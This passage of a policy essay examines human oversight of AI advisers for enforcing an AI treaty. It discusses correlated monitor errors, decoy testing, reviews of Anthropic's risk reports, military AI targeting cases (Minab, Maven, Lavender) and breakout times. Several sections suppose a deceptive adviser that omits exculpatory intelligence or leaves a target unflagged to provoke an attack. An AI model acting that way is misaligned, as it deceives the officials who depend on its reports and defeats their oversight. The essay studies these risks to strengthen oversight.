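| Two alarms, with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two alarms, where the second monitor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two alarms, where the second monitor makes all the same errors | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The third case is the most worrying, because officials could easily mistake it for the second. The second monitor repeats only a tenth of the first one's false alarms, so an official who compared them would think they were making different mistakes. But even this overlap gives two alarms to ten times as many innocent sites as in the second case, which lowers the chance that a site with two alarms is cheating from 91% to 50%.

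The result also depends on how common cheating is. If one site in 100 were cheating instead of one in 1,000, a site that set off a single alarm would have a 50% chance of being a cheater. If one in 10,000 were, the chance would be 1%. An official who got the rate of cheating from the same AI would be relying on it twice.

### Why similar models fail together

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat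 Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

These results don't show how often two treaty monitors would raise the same false alarm, because answering exam questions is a different task from monitoring a treaty. Kim's 60% also covers only cases where both models were wrong. But the trend is bad for officials, who would want to use the most accurate models available, because those were also the most alike.

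Asking an AI to review another AI's work has similar limits. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes using a separate copy of a model as a critic, which helps but has systematic weaknesses. The post also describes AI systems as improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check, as strategic advice about the mine is. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement.

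Two very different models could still make the same mistake if they used the same evidence. If the host government had tampered with the electricity meter, every AI that relied on it would be misled. An independent check therefore needs a separate source of evidence, not just a different model.

Officials might also mistake one source for two. An AI's claim about the mine could reach an official through both a satellite agency and a foreign ministry, and look like two findings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns that leaders making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has influenced their intelligence, because so many surrounding systems use AI. He wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. If the disclosure also named the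 model and its data, officials could tell how many separate sources they had.

### What Petrov knew

The philosopher Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when a person should defer to an AI that is usually more reliable. Some philosophers think that a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, because mixing the two makes mistakes more likely. Lange thinks the AI's answer should count as one strong reason among others, and gives four grounds for withholding deference:

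- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The person has relevant evidence that the AI may not have considered.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a satellite warning system when it signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass on warnings, not to order a launch. He had grounds to doubt the warning, and he reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

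Petrov later explained he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although it could detect missiles only later in their flight. The first reason mattered most because it depended on what Petrov knew about how a nuclear war would start, which a satellite fault could not have changed.

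Petrov's story doesn't prove that a person in the chain of command will prevent disaster, though it is sometimes told as proof. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds were about even, and his superiors might have stopped the process if he had passed the warning on. By the same reasoning, he would also have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles.

Officials at the mine would be less likely to have evidence that the AI lacked. The Soviet system detected flashes and had no theory of nuclear strategy, so Petrov could supply one. A modern AI adviser would have read the published work on nuclear strategy and could explain why a clever attacker might start with five missiles. Officials would have to rely more on Lange's other grounds, especially a separate source that might disagree. Somebody has to set up that source before the crisis, as the Soviet Union did with its radar.

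### How far outsiders can vouch for an adviser

Officials wouldn't need to check every report if independent experts could confirm that the AI itself was trustworthy. The nearest thing to this so far is outside review of AI companies' safety reports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from its models' misalignment is low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder or more occasional misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's own AI.

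In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

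The reviewers' main reason for reassurance, that an AI's limits keep it safe, wouldn't apply to the adviser in an advice-only plan. An AI that could invent new ways to detect secret training, and outwit a government trying to hide it, would be far too capable for that. People would need to trust its alignment, which is the reason for reassurance that Jurkovic and colleagues found least well supported.

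The first team had limited access because it worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In November, a second team had access to much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

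Greater access made it harder to share the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. A treaty body would face a worse version of the same difficulty. A government might accept an inspector's conclusion about a rival's AI without seeing the evidence, but only if it trusted the inspector a great deal.

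Outside review can still improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it. Companies can also miss problems in their own systems. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters. If a developer can overlook such a fault in a filter it built, its promise that its AI has no hidden aims deserves considerable caution.

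### Checks that people could run without AI

The report on the mine contains three claims: that there is a data centre, that its chips are training a forbidden model, and that they will finish in six days. People could check the first fairly well without any AI. Ten thousand advanced chips might use 14 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. If the gas plant turned half its fuel's energy into electricity, it would have to burn 28 megawatts' worth of gas day and night. An engineer with the pipeline company's invoices could check whether the plant was buying that much gas, which a disused mine has no obvious need for. Almost all the electricity would also become heat, which somebody could look for with a thermal camera.

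None of this would show what the chips were doing, because a cryptocurrency operation uses electricity and gives off heat in the same way. An engineer with an ordinary instrument and a probe on the cables might recognise the once-a-second rhythm of training, but attaching the probe requires access to the site or help from somebody who works there. The third claim is even harder to check, because nobody could confirm the six days without knowing the model's size, how much training it still needed and how efficient its algorithms were.

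A treaty could make the officials' task easier by forbidding things they can see. The MIRI researchers' agreement, for example, forbids large groups of chips outside monitored facilities. Under that rule, officials would only need to confirm that the mine contained a data centre to treat it as a violation. They might still have to rely on AI to decide how urgently to respond.

People could also test the monitor with decoys. Airport security systems sometimes insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether staff notice them. Inspectors could fill a shed with electric heaters and vary their power to imitate AI training, or get a friendly company to build a small undeclared data centre. If the AI flagged all 59 decoys in a test, and the decoys resembled real violations, people could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one violation in 20.

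Decoys would test the AI monitor much more efficiently than random inspections of sites it had cleared. If one site in 1,000 had a violation, inspectors would have to visit about 1,000 sites to find a single one, even if the monitor was clearing every site. People would have to plan the decoys without the AI's help and keep the plans off any computer it could read, so that it couldn't recognise the decoys.

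Whistleblowers and spies can supply evidence about intentions, which power meters cannot measure, but they can be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence relied on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. That February, United Nations inspectors visited a site he had described and found a wall blocking the route the trucks had supposedly used. This independent evidence contradicted his account, but the invasion went ahead the following month. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council that the remaining inspections would take months, whereas officials at the mine would have six days.

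## What happened when armed forces acted on AI-assisted intelligence

In some armed forces, AI systems already help to gather and interpret intelligence while people decide whom to stop, board or bomb, much as they would under an advice-only plan. Two cases tested this arrangement during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In one, officials caught a false report just before acting on it, and in the other, American missiles hit a school. Most public information about the two cases comes from journalists' sources, because the Pentagon has published no findings on the school and didn't answer questions about the false report.

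### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was wrong and that an analyst had produced it with AI.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report that looked like any other.

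Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's story, reports that officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the boarding didn't go ahead. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's judgement, but boarding a Chinese ship by force would certainly have been dangerous.

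The officials had the power to refuse and just enough time to do so. The chatbot had misread intelligence that they could still read in the original, but nobody checked it until aircraft had taken off.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's story doesn't settle how the error came to light. This matters because if officials always review the underlying intelligence before a boarding, they can expect to catch the next error of this kind, but if one of them just happened to have doubts, the military was lucky. None of the people preparing to board the ship objected, at least in the published accounts. They had no reason to, since they were relying on the same false report as their commanders.

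A careless analyst might have drawn the same conclusion from the same manifest without AI, although this error probably did depend on the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

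The formatting may have mattered as much as the misreading. Writing a proper intelligence report takes effort, which gives analysts a reason to check a finding first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts have 100 findings and 10 are false. If each report takes a day to write, they might recheck the findings and drop 8 of the false ones, leaving 2 false reports among the 92 they send. If AI can write each report in a minute and make it look just as professional, they might send all 100. The share of false reports would then rise from about 2% to 10%.

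A label disclosing the use of AI might have prompted an earlier check. Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule for nuclear assessments could easily extend to a report like this one. But CNN found that safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no single standard for verifying AI output. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel. Any labeling rule would have to work for all of these agencies and personnel.

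### If the adviser had wanted the ship boarded

The published accounts contain no evidence that the chatbot had an aim of its own. A more capable model would probably have read the manifest correctly, so mistakes like this should become rarer as AI improves.

Deliberate deception would be harder to catch. An AI adviser trying to provoke a confrontation could pick a ship with an ambiguous manifest and leave out the one intercepted message that gave an innocent explanation for the cargo. Officials who checked the underlying intelligence would find that it supported the report. Although the ship case is good evidence that people can catch an AI's honest mistake if they look, it is weak evidence that they could catch a lie.

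The incident is more worrying as evidence about the people who received the report. The chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, yet aircraft still took off because of its output. A deceptive adviser might not need any special skill at manipulation to have the same effect. But officials who have been scared once may demand the source material sooner next time.

The case can't show how often such errors happen. It became public because four people talked to CNN months later. The news rarely covers correct reports written with AI, or false ones that nobody notices.

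### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of the victims were children. In the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises *Los Angeles Times* reporting, explains why that classification remained in place. An analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the digital tool they used had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the satellite imagery was seven years old.

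The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The lapse at Minab had a precedent in the mid-2010s, when some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The link to AI is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Defense One (2026), Maven's main functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards. To generate targets, it cross-references public information with sources that include military databases, so a wrong entry in a database can lead to a wrong recommendation. The Decoder reports that Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude.

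The military has an optional step called target vetting, in which people check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

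Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. When few people know how to verify intelligence, a command can easily skip the check if it is optional.

### What is still in dispute at Minab

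There is no agreed death toll. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports 150 to 175 deaths, including at least 123 children, while The Decoder estimates that 120 children died. Iranian state media put the total at 168 in PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

American responsibility is well supported but has not been officially confirmed. According to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, it was clear to US officials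 within hours that the military was responsible.

The investigation began in March. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Congress was impatient for the results, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that a separate intelligence review was late. The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That month, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) had to assess the strike's legality from the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

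It is also unclear how much warning commanders had. The analyst's note never reached them, but PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Both accounts could be true, because a warning that an entry is old is much less informative than a note that the building has changed. If commanders had no warning at all, they lacked the information they needed, whereas if they bypassed one, they had a reason to check and the power to refuse, but did neither. It would help to know how many targets carried warnings. If 5 out of 1,000 did, commanders could easily have followed them up, but if 600 did, the warnings would hardly have singled out the school.

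AI's role is the most disputed question. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI overstates the findings Erfan describes. According to Bloomberg's sources, the unreleased review lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any.

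Even the best-known figure is ambiguous. The Decoder reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that the military struck 1,000. If both accounts were exactly right and referred to the same targets, commanders would have approved every target AI suggested. More likely, the two accounts describe one figure differently, so it is not reliable evidence of how often commanders refused.

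### Whether it could have happened without AI

A very similar mistake happened in 1999, with no AI involved. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that none of the databases for validating targets contained the embassy's correct location. An intelligence officer telephoned to raise doubts about the building, but the strike went ahead.

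An outdated database is therefore enough to cause such a disaster, and AI may have made the one at Minab more likely by increasing the number of targets. Suppose a targeting process is right 99.9% of the time. With 100 targets, the chance of hitting at least one wrong site is about 10%. With 1,000, it is about 63%. A system that helps planners prepare ten times as many targets can greatly increase the risk of a terrible mistake, even if each target is as likely to be correct as before.

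The military had time to check its targets, but it may not have had enough analysts. The school was a fixed building, the note about it was years old, and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. If one analyst spent an hour on each target, 50 analysts could review 1,000 targets in 20 hours, about half a working week. But Bloomberg's sources mentioned staffing cuts, and Erfan describes the military relying on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours.

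Officials with six days to decide about one mine would be much better off than the commanders at Minab. They could put dozens of people on a single question, as the military could have done with the Chinese ship, which drew attention because the claim about it was so alarming. The school, by contrast, was one entry on a very long list. If an AI monitoring a treaty reported two or three suspicious sites a year, its reports might get the scrutiny that saved the ship. If it reported hundreds at once, officials would be like those commanders, who had the right to refuse each strike but little idea which ones to refuse.

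### More AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still can't correct the official database, so errors remain there until somebody fixes them.

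These changes might well have saved the school. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. A public map is an independent check on the military's old database, and software can do the tedious work of comparing 1,000 buildings with the map.

How much the changes help depends on what people do about targets the AI doesn't flag. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and human reviewers would catch 5 of them without AI, so the military would hit the other five. If AI catches 8 and people still catch half of the rest, the military hits only one. If people stop examining unflagged targets, as experiments on automation bias suggest they might, it hits two. But if AI catches only 4 and people stop examining the rest, it hits six, one more than without AI. The Pentagon could find out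 which case applies by planting errors in practice target lists, much as decoys can be used to test a treaty monitor.

Maven's new checks are better suited to an adviser that makes mistakes than to one that has aims of its own. They can catch stale data, but they also mean that a commander's reasons for doubting a recommendation increasingly come from the system that helped produce it. If a future system aimed to have a site destroyed, it could choose not to flag the site, which would make the commander more confident without adding any protection. A person comparing the target with a public map would still provide some protection.

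### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, which records civilian casualties, looked in Somalia for evidence of Palantir's claim that its technology protects civilians in war. The military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compared the two years before that date with the two years after and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures behind the last row of this table.

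| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, so the software may have contributed to the deaths associated with more strikes even if it identified targets well.

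But the comparison can't separate Maven from other changes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia wouldn't hurt noncombatants. The looser rules covered only about the last nine months of the "before" period but all of the "after" period. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the authority to approve strikes. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges that firm conclusions are almost impossible. The study is consistent with Maven causing deaths, preventing some or making no difference.

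The software was also primitive by today's standards. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, though these figures may not apply to Somalia.

A single case from Syria gives clearer evidence that AI can change what people do. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from work when the attack blew off his right arm and killed them both. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

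Without Maven, the vehicle might have driven away unnoticed. The software correctly detected it, but the commander had to judge whether the people inside were a threat while a raid was under way 300 metres from them. Better detection added a decision without giving the commander more time or information to make it.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most serious claims about hurried approval come from Gaza. Keating cites a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, in which military personnel described acting as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying members of Hamas. They did so despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. According to the magazine's sources, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

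The Israeli army disputed this in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, since officers can still rush the careful examination their army requires.

If the sources are right, giving officers more time to confirm that a target was male would have removed few errors, because most of the people Lavender wrongly identified would also have been men. The officers would have needed evidence that distinguished members of Hamas from other men, and time to examine it. Intelligence officers also misidentified people before they had AI, but they would have taken longer to compile such a long list.

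Witnesses raised a similar concern with members of the US Congress on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN's story about the ship, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule that only required human approval would have changed nothing at Minab, where commanders already had the final say. A more useful rule would make armed forces record how long each reviewer spent on a target, what evidence the reviewer saw and how often reviewers rejected targets.

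## How fast would human enforcers have to act?

The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza were hurrying through a long list. Officials enforcing an AI treaty might have only one site to consider, but they would have to detect the violation, confirm it, choose a response and carry it out before the violator's AI became too powerful to stop.

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the first forbidden step, to reach a capability that enforcement can no longer undo. Response time is how long the enforcers need for their four steps. Human enforcement works only if response time is shorter than breakout time. Both times vary, so being shorter on average isn't enough. If breakout takes 100 days and the response usually takes 80 but occasionally 120, the enforcers will sometimes be too late.

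### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with deadlines like this for decades. Its inspectors check that countries aren't secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice if a bomb's worth goes missing, based on how much more work the material would need before it could be used in a bomb.

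| Material | Estimated time to make a bomb component | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of the same materials, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

If the country has the metal, inspectors could meet their goal and still be about three weeks late. More frequent inspections would help, but it is much safer for the country to have none.

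The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed that approach, giving enforcers more time by slowing down the potential violator. American officials thought Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal aimed to lengthen that time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years, mainly by making Iran remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and give up about 98% of its enriched uranium.

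Iran would still have needed months to turn the uranium into a working weapon, so the enforcers had some extra time. People enforcing an AI treaty might have none, because a model can be used as soon as its training ends.

The IAEA also can't force anyone to comply. Inspectors report what they find, the agency's Board of Governors can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and governments decide whether to impose sanctions or go further. An advice-only plan divides the work the same way, with AI doing much of the inspectors' job. This keeps the means of attack away from whoever gathers the evidence, but it can be very slow. Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006.

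Governments can move much faster if they have prepared. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board declared that Iran was breaching its obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. The IAEA's director general said afterwards that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel's government had acted on its own assessment of the danger, and its plans must have taken far longer than a day to draw up.

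### A hidden project could take years

Nobody has measured the breakout time for dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists it among some 400 open questions. The question covers how long various actors would need to make their own chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

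A reader of *AI 2040* was baffled that a Chinese covert project seems to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, even though the leading companies pause about a year short of it and the project can read their published research. The team replied that most progress comes from computing power. The covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research.

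A list of research questions that followed the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a rule of thumb that an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves AI) would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the rule holds for each tenfold cut, a covert project with a hundredth of the leading companies' computing power would take about 36 times as long, with a range of 12 to 64. A year's work for those companies would then take the covert project about 12 years at the low end of that range, though it could save time by copying some of their methods.

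The assumed size of the project is plausible but could be too small. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those chips aren't all in one secret programme, and some will wear out. But a commenter on the team's list points out that the team's own median estimate of what China could hide is 1.5 million. By the rule of thumb, a project three times as large would be a little over twice as fast, so it would take about four years instead of ten.

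Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the estimate. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a little over four years of progress would make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips. The covert project could then train what only the largest companies could train before. Plan A therefore tries to hold back new algorithms while letting computing power grow, and the claim of a decade depends on whether regulators can do that.

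A long breakout time should also deter governments from starting a secret project. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader quotes the scenario's estimate that such a project has less than a 10% chance of winning, which would make it not worth starting. The reader objects that China might gain from the deal anyway, because it slows America down, and could run a secret project as a small extra bet. If so, enforcers should expect attempts even when they are unlikely to succeed.

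### A violator that already has the chips

A government could instead break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres for forbidden research. Other countries would notice almost immediately, since their monitoring equipment would stop sending data. But the violator would have a large share of the world's chips rather than 1%, so its breakout time would be much shorter.

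*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Eli Lifland's estimates of the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world. Lifland, one of Plan A's writers, gives a median of about one year if companies race and about six years under Plan A, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Forethought's researchers guess that once AI does all the research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They put the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. A project that would otherwise take a year would take four months at three times the recent rate and about 36 days at ten times.

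*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presents its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. Still, a one-in-five chance is far too high for a treaty body to ignore. The paper also quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a project could go from 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. If that happened, officials who acted a month late would face a far more capable opponent than the one they had been discussing.

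Breakout could also get faster even if everyone kept the agreement. Kokotajlo says in an interview for Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if a deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, has called these extra chips "dry tinder". In Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows 300-fold, from about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034.

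If the rule of thumb also works in reverse, ten times as many chips would shorten a one-year takeoff to two months, and 300 times as many would shorten it to about four days. The second figure is almost certainly too low, because some experiments take weeks however many chips are available. But the prospect of a much faster takeoff explains why the Plan A team wants each side to destroy its new data centres if the deal fails. That would restore roughly the old breakout time, as long as both sides finished before the shorter breakout time ran out.

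### Eighty-eight days

Suppose people need 30 days to detect a violation, 14 to confirm it, 14 to decide and 30 to act, for a total of 88 days. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic. Under the Iran deal, a dispute about access to a suspect site could last 24 days before Iran had to let inspectors in.

The table compares this with two faster arrangements. In the first, AI does the detecting and confirming in 4 days. In the second, governments have also approved an order in advance, so officials need only 1 day to decide and soldiers or engineers only 5 days to cut the power.

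| Days needed | People alone | AI detects and confirms | AI, with an order approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Decide | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Act | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 88 | 48 | 10 |
| Days left if breakout takes a year | 277 | 317 | 355 |
| Days left if breakout takes 36 days | −52 | −12 | 26 |

If breakout takes a year, human enforcers can act in time without AI, with nine months to spare. If it takes 36 days, they are far too slow. AI saves 40 days, but that still isn't enough. Deciding and acting alone take 44 days, so enforcers would be eight days late even if AI spotted every violation instantly.

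It is better to prepare the action in advance than to rush the decision. If officials cut their deliberation to one day but still need 30 to act, the total is 35 days, one day inside the limit. If they keep all 14 days for deliberation but can act in 5, the total is 23, with 13 days to spare. Engineers can work out how to disconnect a power plant, and lawyers can draft the order, long before anyone knows which plant it will be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends similar preparation on a larger scale, with governments building an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development) before they agree to use it.

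A decision may still take more than fourteen days if the evidence is unclear. A commenter on *AI 2040* imagines an Indian company publishing a training method that makes its AI subtly smarter. Academics email the American regulator, which has only 200 staff and is also handling complaints about an ocean data centre that harms fish. A worrying test result arrives a month later. The regulator takes another month to call the president, who is busy with a war. By then everyone has copied the method. The delays in this story come from uncertainty about whether there is anything to decide, not from a long debate about whether to act.

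The mine shows that a long breakout time helps only if somebody detects the violation reasonably early. A small hidden project might have taken years to get going, but the officials learned of it so late that they have only six days. With an approved order, they need one day to decide and five to cut the power, so they will fail if the AI's forecast overestimates their time by a day.

### Orders approved in advance

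In the 2015 Iran deal, governments negotiated and approved enforcement in advance, so nobody could stall it in 2025. Any of the major powers in the deal could report a serious violation to the Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later.

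In that case, though, three governments chose when to start the countdown, and they had been arguing with Iran for years about facts they knew well. An order triggered by an AI's alarm is more dangerous.

Officials with only a day to act would respond to more false alarms because they couldn't wait for a slow second check, such as a visit or an informant's report. If only one alarm in eleven is genuine, as in the earlier calculation for a single monitor, an order that takes effect on the first alarm will cut power to ten innocent sites for every guilty one. Officials could raise the alarm threshold, but then they would miss more violations or catch them later.

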